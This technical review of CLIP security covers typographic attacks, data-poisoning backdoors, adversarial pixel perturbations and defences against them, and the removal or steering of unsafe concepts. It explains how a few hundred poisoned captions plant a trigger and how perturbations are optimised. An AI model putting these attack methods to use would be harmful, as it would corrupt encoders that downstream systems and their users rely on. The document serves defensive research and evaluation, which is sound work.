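The largest gain was 22.06 points, for ViT-G. Hufe and colleagues report that Dyslexify removed at most 10.1% of a model's heads. That figure is for ViT-L and assumes 288 heads, or 12 per layer. ViT-L has 384 heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers, so the share is closer to 7.6%.

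All five models lost less than one point of accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 pictures, but the stopping rule was designed to ensure this. Other datasets are a fairer test, and losses on those were also mostly below one point, though ViT-L lost 1.2 on food and 1.7 on aircraft. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 pictures with attack words, Dyslexify raised accuracy by 11.9 to 16.6 points.

Removing the text-reading heads also worked on a medical model that classifies skin lesions. Adding misleading words to a set of melanoma pictures reduced the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads raised it to 81.4%. The researchers had chosen those heads using a different set of lesions.

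Blurring beat Dyslexify on every model and changed clean accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. But it has to run on each new picture, while Dyslexify changes the model once. The comparison used only computer fonts, which are probably easier for a text detector to find than handwriting on a crumpled note.

Hufe and colleagues didn't test Dyslexify against attackers who know about it. They argue that typographic attacks can't be optimised with gradients, but an attacker could still try many fonts, sizes and positions and keep whatever works. Dyslexify also protects only the class token, and many chat models use the patch vectors, which still contain the text.

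### Finding the heads without class labels

Dyslexify's score measures where a head attends, but not what it copies. The November 2026 preprint *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* tries to measure both. For each head in the last fifth of the layers, it trains a separate sparse dictionary, similar to an SAE, that breaks the head's output into features. A joint decoder uses all the features to predict the whole attention layer's output. Each feature belongs to one head, so a text feature can be traced to the head that produces it.

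The Clarity Score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the pictures that most strongly activate a feature. A feature for mallards scores high because its pictures look alike. A feature for lettering scores low because it might respond to a shampoo bottle, a book cover and an engraved plaque. The method averages the scores of each head's features and selects the heads whose average is more than one standard deviation below their layer's average.

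The second score, nTAS, uses pictures with text added along one edge. Write $a_j$ for the head's attention to position $j$, and $g_j$ for how strongly the information copied from there activates a feature. The effect of paying more attention to that position is

$$r_j=\max\Big(0,\;a_j\big(g_j-\textstyle\sum_i a_ig_i\big)\Big),\qquad \text{nTAS}=\frac{\bar r_{\text{text}}}{\bar r_{\text{text}}+\bar r_{\text{other}}}$$

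where $\bar r_{\text{text}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{other}}$ are averages over the patches with and without text. If they are 0.4 and 0.1, nTAS is 0.8, which means the feature depends mostly on the text. A head could look at the text and still get a low nTAS if what it copied from there didn't activate its features.

The two scores tended to pick out the same heads, although they are calculated differently. The Clarity Score has a weakness because it relies on CLIP to measure how similar pictures are. When the researchers added words from a set of five to the scoring pictures, CLIP rated pictures with the same word as similar. The score's correlation with the heads' measured effects fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H/14. Comparing the same pictures with DINOv2, an image-only model, avoided the problem.

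To suppress a selected head, the method moves all its attention to the class token. It can do this for every picture or only when the head's output is unusually strong. For the second option, the researchers record the average size $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the head's contribution on pictures without text. They suppress the head on a new picture if its contribution $\varphi$ satisfies

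$$\frac{\varphi-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta$$

With $\mu=2.0$, $\sigma=0.4$ and $\theta=1$, for example, a contribution of 2.6 would trigger suppression and one of 2.3 would not.

In four of the ten set-ups, the best threshold $\theta$ was only 0.25. If a head's contributions followed a bell curve, the method would suppress that head on about 40% of pictures without any text, so a contribution can exceed the threshold without being unusually strong. The researchers also chose $\theta$ by measuring accuracy on labelled attack pictures. Only the always-on version that uses the Clarity Score needs neither labels nor attack examples.

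The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five models. Disentangling and PAINT each contain fewer than 200 photos, with words on sticky notes. The last column is for generated pictures with more varied text, such as neon signs and billboards.

| Defence | Clean pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Varied text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
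| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity Score, always on | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Clarity Score, when triggered | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| nTAS, always on | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| nTAS, when triggered | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

The improvement of "up to 46.9%" in the preprint's abstract is a gain of 46.9 percentage points by one model, ViT-H/14, on Disentangling, where the always-on version of Clarity Score raised accuracy from 39.4% to 86.2%. The set is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the gain is wide, from 39.4 to 54.4 points. The version that suppresses only when triggered raised the same model's accuracy by 38.1 points.

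The abstract also gives a loss of up to 1% on clean pictures, but that figure is an average over models. ViT-bigG/14 lost 3.3 points with the always-on Clarity Score version, and suppressing heads only when triggered reduced the loss to 0.4 points.

The new method clearly beats Dyslexify on Disentangling, but its lead is much smaller elsewhere. The Dyslexify figures in the table come from the preprint's own rerun. Hufe and colleagues' published results average 68.5% on RTA-100, 70.7% on Disentangling and 72.2% on PAINT, and the PAINT average is higher than that of any version of the new method.

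The choice of heads matters. In 20 trials per model, the researchers suppressed random sets of late heads, each with the same number of heads as they had selected with the Clarity Score. The average effect on pictures with added words ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 4 to 12 points. Suppressing the heads selected with the Clarity Score worked better than suppressing the best random set on all five models, though by only 0.2 points on ViT-bigG/14.

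The selected heads seem to respond more to letter shapes than to readable words. Scrambled characters gave nearly the same nTAS ranking of heads as real words in ViT-B/16, and a similar ranking in ViT-H/14. Changing the wording of an attack is therefore unlikely to get around the defence, but heavily warped or faint lettering might.

### A model that cannot read

These defences also weaken the models' ability to read text, which many applications need. Hufe and colleagues asked the edited models to match pictures of words with the right entry in a short list. Accuracy fell from 65.8% to 35.5% for ViT-L and from 63.5% to 51.3% for ViT-H. Across all the models and two list lengths, it fell by about 8 to 30 percentage points. The November preprint does not measure this loss for its own method.

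Clean accuracy on ImageNet doesn't reveal the problem with a model that can't read, because recognising a dog rarely requires reading. But two road signs may differ only in their words, and a scanned contract is almost all text. The picture in a hateful meme may be harmless without its caption, so a moderation filter that can't read could let the meme through. Even a single letter can matter, such as the "R" that often marks the patient's right side on an X-ray.

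Suppressing attention heads only when text is detected protects accuracy on pictures without text, but it is still likely to impair the reading of signs and documents. Blurring the text has the same drawback unless the system reads it first and handles it separately.

An edited encoder is a reasonable choice for a task such as classifying skin lesions, where nothing written on the picture should affect the answer. For moderation, an operator could run both the original and edited encoders and send a picture to a human reviewer when the two labels disagree. This would double the compute needed for encoding, and the operator would have to check how often harmless pictures with text cause a disagreement.

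## Can bad training data or small pixel changes break the match?

Both bad training data and small pixel changes can break the match. An attacker who puts a few hundred false captions in the training data can make CLIP misidentify any picture that contains a small patch. An attacker without access to the training data can get a similar result by making pixel changes too small for people to notice. Several defences work well in small experiments, but most require something the defender may not have, such as clean data or a second encoder they trust.

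### How a few false captions plant a trigger

An attacker plants a backdoor by adding the same mark, called a trigger, to many different pictures and giving each one a caption about a chosen target. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) used a small patch as the trigger and needed to poison only 300 of the 3 million pairs in the Conceptual Captions dataset (0.01%). They also tested targeted poisoning, which changes how the model classifies one specific picture and needs no trigger. That took three pairs (0.0001%).

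A few hundred poisoned pairs are enough because the patch predicts its captions so reliably. Suppose the target is "basketball" and 1,000 clean captions in the 3 million contain the word. The attack adds 300 more, so the word appears in about one caption in 2,300. Every picture with the patch has a "basketball" caption, so the patch makes the word about 2,300 times as likely as it is in a random caption. A real basketball predicts the word less reliably, because many captions of pictures with a ball mention the player or the score instead. By the same calculation as for written words in pictures, training tends to raise the cosine between the patch and the word by (log 2300)/100, or about 0.077. The poisoned pictures have only the patch in common, so the encoder can fit all 300 by learning one simple feature.

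The backdoor hardly affects results on pictures without the patch, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal it. CLIP's training set had 400 million pairs, so the same shares would be 40,000 and 400 pairs. These experiments don't show whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of pairs.

The backdoor affects other systems because it changes the embedding. A company might train a new classifier on the frozen, backdoored encoder, using only clean pictures. The classifier learns where basketball pictures lie in the shared space, and the encoder puts patched pictures there too, so the classifier labels them as basketball. An image search or filter built on that encoder would make the same mistake. The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) describes this transfer between tasks as a defining feature of contrastive backdoors.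 The damage depends on the task, since a classifier with no basketball class can't label a picture as basketball.

### Replacing suspicious captions during training

A developer who trains the encoder can try to break the link between the trigger and the false captions. RoCLIP, from 2023, regularly replaces each picture's caption with the most similar one from a random pool. A dog picture with a trigger patch added then probably gets a caption about a dog. But the method has to measure similarity with a model that is still being trained, and it compares only whole-image and whole-caption embeddings.

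Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, compare image patches with individual words instead. Write $S_{uv}$ for the similarity between patch $u$ and word $v$. Their method, OTCCLIP, finds the cheapest way to pair them up:

$$\min_{T\ge 0}\ \sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\,(1-S_{uv})$$

Here $T_{uv}$ is the amount of patch $u$ assigned to word $v$, and the amounts for each patch and each word must add up to a fixed total. An extra term makes the calculation faster.

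In an invented example, a picture has two patches, one showing a dog and the other grass. The dog patch has a similarity of 0.8 with the word "dog", the grass patch has a similarity of 0.7 with "grass", and the crossed pairs score much lower. Distance is one minus similarity, so if each patch and word carries half the weight, the optimal plan has a total distance of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. If no word in the caption "basketball court" has a similarity above 0.2 with either patch, that caption has a total distance of at least 0.8. OTCCLIP therefore picks the caption about the dog.

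Zhang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a million image-caption pairs and poisoned 0.5% of them, 50 times the rate Carlini and Terzis used for backdoors. The table compares OTCCLIP with ordinary training, RoCLIP and SAFECLIP. SAFECLIP matches images with captions only on pairs it judges safe, and is unrelated to Safe-CLIP, a method for removing unsafe concepts. The attack columns show the percentage of attacks that succeeded. A blended trigger is a faint pattern laid over the image.

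| Training | Targeted poisoning | Patch trigger | Blended trigger | Zero-shot accuracy, average of ten datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 93.3 | 99.3 | 10.4 |
| RoCLIP | 56.3 | 11.7 | 23.7 | 9.3 |
| SAFECLIP | 6.3 | 0 | 5.5 | 11.7 |
| OTCCLIP | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 13.1 |

OTCCLIP did best against every attack without lowering average accuracy, but on COCO, 6.25% of targeted attacks still succeeded. All the rates for targeted poisoning are multiples of 6.25%, so each was probably measured on just 16 target pictures.

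It is also hard to say how much OTCCLIP would reduce a full-sized model's performance. The models tested labelled about 10% of ImageNet pictures correctly, while OpenAI's best reached 76.2%. A weak model may lose little when OTCCLIP replaces a picture's own caption with a similar one, but a model trained on billions of pairs may depend on details found only in the original. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the matching adds computing time, which could be a problem with very large datasets.

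### Repairing or scanning a finished model

Most people who use CLIP download it and never see its training data. CleanCLIP (2023) lets them fine-tune the finished model on clean pairs to weaken the trigger. Kuniyilh and Machacy describe it as a defence for pretraining, but the papers that compare it with other defences treat it as fine-tuning or retraining. Either way, users need data they know is clean.

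A user can also try to find out whether a model has a backdoor. In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published AMDET, a scanner for text encoders, where the trigger is a word or phrase in the prompt. They noticed that a trigger draws the encoder's attention away from the other words. The vectors at all positions in the prompt then become very similar, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8.

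AMDET looks for an input that has this effect:

1. It inserts an adjustable vector $v$ near the start of several thousand ordinary prompts.
2. It adjusts $v$ so that the vectors within each prompt become alike, the prompt's embedding moves away from its original value, and it also moves away from what a trusted copy of the model gives for the same input.
3. If it finds such a vector, it checks how the loss changes around it. Planted triggers tend to lie in a smooth, bowl-shaped region.

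The last step is necessary because clean models can also contain such vectors. Wang and colleagues found one in OpenAI's official CLIP, but no sign that anyone had planted it. When they inserted the vector into a prompt, an image generator produced nearly the same picture every time, regardless of the rest of the prompt.

Tests of AMDET covered 1,800 models with backdoors and 1,800 without. A scan took five to six minutes on one graphics card. The average F1 score, which combines the share of backdoors found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 89.9%. For SigLIP, AMDET raised no false alarms but missed about one backdoor in five. For CLIP models whose trigger imitated another text, it found 91.7% of the backdoors, and 87.3% of its alarms were correct.

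That last figure would be much lower in practice, because half of the test models had backdoors. The CLIP results imply that AMDET flagged about 13% of the clean models. If only one model in 100 on a download site had a backdoor, roughly 6% of the models AMDET flagged would actually have one. A flag from AMDET is therefore more useful as a reason to investigate a model than as proof that it has a backdoor.

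Scanning doesn't reduce clean accuracy, since it leaves the model unchanged, but it needs the full weights and a trusted copy. Without the comparison to the trusted copy, AMDET found no backdoors. It also doesn't search for triggers in images. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that stay dormant in a released encoder and appear only after the user fine-tunes it.

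### Removing triggers from individual pictures

*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents CLIPGuard, a defense for users who can only send pictures to an encoder and read the embeddings. It assumes that a backdoor trigger is a small region with an unusually large effect on the embedding.

CLIPGuard divides a picture into a grid, masks one cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. It outlines the objects in the most sensitive cells and fills in each one with plausible background. For each region $r$, it then computes

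$$\text{Score}(r)=\alpha\,\lVert x_r-x\rVert+\beta\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t}\,(x\cdot t-x_r\cdot t)$$

where $x$ is the original embedding, $x_r$ is the embedding after the region has gone, and the sum runs over the $k$ texts that matched the original picture best. A high score means that the region was largely responsible for the model's answer, so CLIPGuard leaves it out of the final picture.

The main object in a clean photo can meet the same description. If CLIPGuard removes the only dog from a photo, the label "dog" no longer fits. This may explain part of the drop in accuracy on clean photos, from 90.0% to 84.0% on STL-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. The next table gives average percentages for four kinds of trigger on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The other methods need access to the model's internals, its training data or clean examples.

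| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success, patch | Attack success, blended | Attack success, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 93.2 | 99.4 | 98.1 |
| CleanCLIP | 53.3 | 9.1 | 19.5 | 41.2 |
| CleanerCLIP | 54.0 | 7.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| PAR | 52.3 | 11.6 | 2.1 | 27.1 |
| ABD | 51.6 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| CLIPGuard | 54.7 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 |

CLIPGuard had the lowest average attack success and lost the least accuracy. PAR beat it on blended triggers, presumably because a pattern spread over the whole picture has no single region to remove.

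The test models were unusual, though. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy planted each backdoor by fine-tuning CLIP on data in which 10% of the pictures had a trigger, a thousand times Carlini and Terzis's rate. Even before any defence was applied, these models labelled only 58.3% of clean pictures correctly with ten classes, while the 2021 CLIP model in the SigLIP 2 comparison labelled 68.3% correctly with all 1,000. The table is therefore a fair comparison of the defences on the same models, but a poor guide to how much each would reduce the accuracy of a model that started out more accurate. CLIPGuard also takes about a second per ImageNet picture, and one of its thresholds has to be set for each dataset, which is difficult without examples.

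### Comparing an encoder with others

Large image encoders trained separately tend to agree on which pictures are similar. If one encoder places a picture among basketballs and two others place it among dogs, the first may have a backdoor. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to train a network that scores how well an encoder's embedding fits the embeddings that trusted reference encoders give for the same picture. The network is trained on matched embeddings from the same picture and mismatched ones from different pictures, so it needs no labels or examples of attacks.

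The score is an energy $E$, which is low when the embeddings fit together. For the ideal energy function, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E]\ \ge\ I(Z;R)$$

where $Z$ is the suspect encoder's embedding, $R$ stands for the reference embeddings, and the mutual information $I(Z;R)$ measures how much one reveals about the other. The more the encoders normally agree, the easier it is to spot a mismatch. The theorem covers embeddings of randomly chosen other pictures, however. An attacker who makes a wolf look like a dog would cause a smaller mismatch than one who makes it look like a basketball.

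A related network repairs the embedding. It learns to remove random noise from clean embeddings, using the references as a guide, and then removes the effect of a trigger in the same way. With SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 as references, it reduced attack success on two CLIP backdoors to 0%. Accuracy was 64.0% on clean pictures and 54.8% on pictures with the trigger. Across seven attacks on an image-only encoder, attack success fell from 99.2% to 3.4% with no loss of clean accuracy.

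The method depends on the references. In a harder test with four references, the attacker knew about the defence and could corrupt some of them too. With all four clean, accuracy on triggered pictures was 62.5%. Corrupting DINOv2 or either of two others had little effect, but corrupting SigLIP 2 reduced accuracy to 32.4% and let 25.7% of attacks succeed. When SigLIP 2 and DINOv2, the two references used in the main experiments, were both corrupted, 70.3% of attacks succeeded.

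Encoders trained separately can still fail in the same way. Poisoned pictures on the public web could end up in several companies' datasets, and encoders that learned the same trigger would give the same wrong answer. A user who fully trusts SigLIP 2 might also do better to switch to it. The defence makes most sense for someone who has already built a system around another encoder's embeddings and can't easily change encoders.

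### Small changes to the pixels

An adversarial perturbation needs no tampering with the training data. The attacker takes a finished encoder and searches for a tiny change to one picture that moves its embedding to where they want it. Write $I$ for the pixels, $f$ for the image encoder and $t$ for the embedding of the attacker's text. The search is for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ f(I+\delta)\cdot t$$

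The condition means that no colour value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, often 4/255 of the full range.

Small pixel changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose the score changes by an average of 0.0001 per unit change in each value. Changing one value by 4/255 then adds less than 0.000002 to the score. Changing all of them, each in the direction that raises the score, adds 150,528 × 4/255 × 0.0001, or about 0.24. Real encoders aren't linear, so this is only a rough estimate, but a difference of 0.05 is enough for a confident label.

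Like a backdoor, one altered picture can mislead many systems because they share the same encoder. If the picture's embedding matches "a bowl of soup" better than any other description, a classifier with that label will choose the label, an image search for soup will return the picture, and a filter will treat the picture as soup. The attacker needs the encoder's weights but no knowledge of the systems that use it. The attack also works without a target text, because pushing the embedding as far as possible from its original position disrupts whatever relies on it.

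### Training an encoder to resist them

The usual defence is adversarial fine-tuning. At each step, the training program searches for the most harmful perturbation of each picture, then adjusts the encoder to handle it correctly. TeCoA, from 2022, defines "correctly" with text. It freezes the embeddings $t_c$ of the class descriptions and trains the image encoder to choose the right class $y$ despite the perturbation:

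$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{s\,f(I+\delta)\cdot t_y}}{\sum_c e^{s\,f(I+\delta)\cdot t_c}}$$

This needs labelled pictures and protects only the distinctions between the labelled classes. The embeddings can still shift in ways that harm other tasks and any system trained on the old embeddings.

FARE, from 2024, uses no labels or text. It keeps a copy $f_0$ of the original encoder and trains the new one to give a perturbed picture the embedding that the original gave the clean picture:

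$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert f(I+\delta)-f_0(I)\rVert^2$$

If the distance inside the formula is at most $d$, the picture's score with any text embedding of length one can change by at most $d$. The lead of one caption over another can change by at most $d$ times the distance between the two captions' embeddings. For captions with a cosine of 0.8, that distance is about 0.63, so $d=0.05$ can shift the lead by at most 0.032. FARE therefore also protects captions not used in training, and a developer can put the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest. But training only makes $d$ small on average for the attacks it tries, so a small $d$ is not guaranteed for every picture.

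Both methods make a model more resistant to attack but usually reduce its accuracy on clean pictures, and a larger $\varepsilon$ reduces it further. Robust accuracy, the share of perturbed pictures that a model labels correctly, means little without the size of $\varepsilon$ and the strength of the attack.

Chen and colleagues offer an alternative that doesn't change the encoder's weights. Their repair network averaged 63.7% accuracy on pictures perturbed by five standard adversarial attacks. They counted the remaining 36.3% as successful attacks, so that figure includes pictures the model would have misclassified anyway. The repair is clearly less effective here than against backdoors. An attacker with the weights of the reference encoders could search for a perturbation that moves all the embeddings together, which would remove the disagreement that the method relies on.

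## Can unsafe concepts be removed or steered inside CLIP?

Researchers can make CLIP respond much less to nudity, violence and other unsafe content, but their experiments don't show that the concepts have been removed. Some methods change the encoder's weights, which affects every input and every system that uses the new encoder. Others edit the activations while the model processes an image, so an operator can adjust the edit or switch it off.

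### Safe-CLIP gives unsafe inputs harmless embeddings

*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi et al., 2023) fine-tunes both of CLIP's encoders so that an unsafe input gets roughly the same embedding as a harmless version of it. For example, the embedding of "a man waving a gun in a kitchen" should be close to that of "a man cooking in a kitchen".

This requires training data in groups of four: a safe photo, its caption, an unsafe rewrite of the caption and a matching unsafe image. The researchers built a dataset of 165,000 such quadruplets, called ViSU, starting from COCO photos and captions. To write the unsafe captions, they fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, a language model with safety training, on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe sentences. They then trained it to prefer rewrites that were clearly unsafe but close to the original caption. An image generator made pictures from the unsafe captions. The unsafe content covers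 20 categories, including hate, nudity, theft, drug use and weapons.

Write $x_i$ and $t_i$ for the new encoders' embeddings of a safe picture and its caption, and $u_i$ and $w_i$ for those of the unsafe picture and caption. A superscript 0 marks an embedding from the original encoders, which stay frozen. Two of the four losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{redirect}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(u_i\cdot x_i^0+w_i\cdot t_i^0\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(x_i\cdot x_i^0+t_i\cdot t_i^0\big)$$

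The redirection loss pulls each unsafe input toward the original CLIP embedding of its safe counterpart. The preservation loss keeps the embeddings of safe inputs where they were. The other two losses use ordinary contrastive training to redirect and preserve across images and text. One matches unsafe captions with safe images and unsafe images with safe captions, and the other keeps safe pairs matched. Because all the targets come from the original encoders, developers can put the new encoders into an existing system without retraining the rest.

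Poppi and colleagues tested the result on real pictures from three collections. NudeNet and a list of web addresses supplied pictures of nudity and pornography, and SMID, a psychology database, supplied pictures of harm, discrimination and similar subjects. The table shows the percentage of unsafe queries that returned an unsafe item as the top result, and the percentage of unsafe pictures for which the chat model LLaVA wrote an unsafe description.

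| Test | Model | NudeNet | Web addresses | SMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text query, unsafe image returned | CLIP | 57.1 | 55.2 | 47.8 |
| | Safe-CLIP | 8.4 | 9.8 | 16.7 |
| Image query, unsafe text returned | CLIP | 65.6 | 57.4 | 41.4 |
| | Safe-CLIP | 28.8 | 24.7 | 34.5 |
| Unsafe description by LLaVA | CLIP | 62.6 | 46.8 | 22.2 |
| | Safe-CLIP | 26.7 | 19.4 | 11.7 |

The paper reports that unsafe search results fell by more than 45 points for images and 30 for texts on all three collections, but its table shows reductions that large only for the two nudity collections. On SMID, the reductions were 31 and 7 points. Pictures of cruelty or discrimination probably depend more on context, which makes them harder to redirect.

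LLaVA uses only CLIP's image encoder, so the last two rows show that the edit works on the image encoder alone. Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder. Given ViSU's unsafe captions, it produced unsafe images in 26.2% of attempts with the original encoder and 3.6% with Safe-CLIP's. On I2P, a collection of prompts written by users of image generators, the rate fell only from 35.7% to 22.2%. The ViSU captions came from the same language model as the training data, so the I2P result better indicates how the edit would perform in use.

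### SafeR-CLIP and the cost in accuracy

Safe-CLIP classifies ordinary images much less accurately than the original CLIP. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) retrained Safe-CLIP and measured its zero-shot accuracy on 11 datasets of objects, pets, flowers, cars, textures and other subjects. It averaged 52.2%, compared with 74.3% for the original CLIP.

They blame two features of the training. First, many of ViSU's unsafe and safe captions don't match. One unsafe caption describes a gun on a table next to a child, and its safe counterpart describes a cake next to some fruit. Pulling the unsafe caption toward the safe one distorts the embedding space more than necessary. Second, the contrastive loss treats every other safe caption in the batch as a wrong match, so it pushes the gun picture away from "a kid sitting at a table with some food", which would be a much better target.

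SafeR-CLIP makes three changes. For each unsafe caption, it uses the original text encoder to find the closest safe caption in the whole dataset, and takes that caption and its photo as the new targets. It also replaces the batch of wrong answers with a single one, the input's own unsafe partner. If $\hat t_i$ is the closest safe caption, the loss for an unsafe picture is

$$\log\big(1+e^{\,u_i\cdot w_i^0-u_i\cdot \hat t_i^{\,0}}\big)$$

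If the picture has a cosine of 0.30 with its unsafe caption and 0.15 with the safe one, the loss is $\log(1+e^{0.15})$, or about 0.77. Training that reverses the two cosines lowers the loss to 0.62 without moving any other safe caption further away. The third change is to start training with pairs whose captions are already similar and add harder pairs later.

The table gives the models' results as percentages. NSFWCaps is a new test set of 1,000 quadruplets in which the unsafe caption differs from the safe one only in a detail, such as a handgun added next to a vase of flowers. For an unsafe query, the correct answer is its safe counterpart.

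| Model | Zero-shot accuracy, 11 datasets | Safe caption finds its image, ViSU | Unsafe caption finds safe image, ViSU | Unsafe caption finds safe image, NSFWCaps | Unsafe image finds safe caption, NSFWCaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.3 | 36.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 7.9 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on safe pairs only | 67.3 | 54.5 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 13.1 |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2 | 49.1 | 14.5 | 35.4 | 47.1 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2 | 52.0 | 27.9 | 79.5 | 72.3 |

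The "up to 8.0%" in the paper's abstract is the difference between Safe-CLIP's 52.2% and SafeR-CLIP's 60.2%. SafeR-CLIP recovers 8 of the 22 points that Safe-CLIP lost and is still 14 points below the original CLIP. Half of the remaining loss may have little to do with safety, since fine-tuning on ViSU's safe pairs alone lowered the score by 7 points. An operator who tested only searches with safe captions would miss these losses. Those searches improved in all three fine-tuned models, presumably because ViSU and its test set both come from COCO.

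The paper's main idea, choosing the nearest safe target, accounts for only part of the gain. Replacing the batch of wrong answers raised zero-shot accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%, using the nearest targets raised it to 58.6%, and ordering the training data added the rest. Replacing the wrong answers also produced practically all of the improvement for unsafe captions on ViSU, while the nearest targets mainly helped with unsafe images.

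SafeR-CLIP causes a similar loss of accuracy in other models. It reduced a large SigLIP encoder's zero-shot accuracy from 83.8% to 76.6%, while Safe-CLIP's training reduced it to 71.3%. When Yousaf and colleagues put their edited SigLIP encoder into LLaVA-OneVision, a newer chat model, the chat model's unsafe output on NudeNet pictures fell from 19.6% to 9.4%, and its scores on three general tests fell by 1.4 to 3.8 points. A chat model may be able to make up for some of the encoder's loss.

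Steering the image generator can reduce unsafe images more than editing CLIP does. In Yousaf and colleagues' tests on I2P, Stable Diffusion's average rate of unsafe images was 37.1% with the original text encoder, 16.1% with Safe-CLIP and 16.0% with SafeR-CLIP. Safe Latent Diffusion, which leaves CLIP unchanged and steers the generator away from a list of unsafe concepts, lowered the rate to 12.1% at its strongest setting.

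### Whether the concept is gone or has moved

The losses train the model to place unsafe inputs near safe ones, but this does not necessarily remove the unsafe information. Fahim and colleagues' experiment with two image encoders showed that a linear classifier can separate sets of embeddings that lie very close together. Edited embeddings of guns could likewise lie close to those of harmless scenes and still differ from them consistently. Researchers would have to train a new classifier on the edited embeddings to see whether it can tell safe from unsafe inputs. The main experiments in both papers instead measure search results, generated images and generated text.

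With Safe-CLIP's image encoder, LLaVA still wrote unsafe descriptions for more than a quarter of the NudeNet pictures, which suggests that the encoder retains some of the information. Safe-CLIP's losses act only on the final embedding, but LLaVA reads the patch vectors from an earlier layer.

Further fine-tuning might also bring the concept back. When Poppi and colleagues built their dataset, they needed only 100 pairs of sentences to undo Llama 2-Chat's safety training. Llama 2-Chat is a language model, so the result may not carry over to CLIP's encoders. Either way, anyone who wants the unsafe concepts can download the original CLIP.

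Redirection also makes moderation harder. If a photo of a gun gets the embedding of a child at a table, a filter that searches for guns will miss it. An operator who wants to block content or warn people needs an encoder that keeps safe and unsafe inputs apart. *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) presents HySAC, which takes a different approach and places the embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry with far more room away from its centre. Yousaf and colleagues consider such approaches incompatible with downstream applications for now. The reason may be that existing chat models and image generators expect embeddings from an ordinary flat space.

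### Editing activations at run time

Most run-time edits use an SAE trained on the activation vectors $v$ of one layer. To steer the model, the operator changes the activation of one feature from $z_k$ to a chosen value $\alpha$, adds the difference along the feature's direction $d_k$, and passes the result on to the next layer:

$$v'=\hat v+(\alpha-z_k)\,d_k$$

where $\hat v$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $v$. If the feature has an activation of 3, setting $\alpha=0$ subtracts three times its direction, and $\alpha=-2$ subtracts five times. A large positive value inserts the concept into a picture that doesn't contain it.

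The formula replaces $v$ with a reconstruction, so the output can change even if the operator edits nothing. Using $v+(\alpha-z_k)d_k$ avoids this. Both versions edit only the image encoder, so text embeddings do not change.

### How many features can steer CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how precisely a feature controls CLIP's output. They gave CLIP a vocabulary of 5,000 words and used the softmax to turn each picture's scores into a probability for every word. Then they set one feature to a very high value at every position in the picture and compared the probabilities before ($P$) and after ($\tilde P$):

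$$S_f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c}\big(\tilde P_i(c)-P_i(c)\big)^2$$

The outer sum runs over the $n$ pictures and the inner sum over the words. Suppose no word has much probability at first. If the feature moves all the probability to "dragon", the score is about 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over ten words, the score is about 10 × 0.1², or 0.1.

A feature counted as steerable if it scored above 0.1. In a sample of 12,000 features from the last layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32 model, 1,322 (11%) met this threshold, and around 100 moved nearly all the probability to one word. In the deeper layers, 10–15% of features were steerable, and the share of steerable neurons in CLIP itself was similar.

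The score has two weaknesses that matter for safety. It doesn't measure whether the promoted words are related, so a feature that promotes both "carrot" and "organization" can get a passing score. It also comes from extreme settings, so it is weak evidence of what a mild edit would do.

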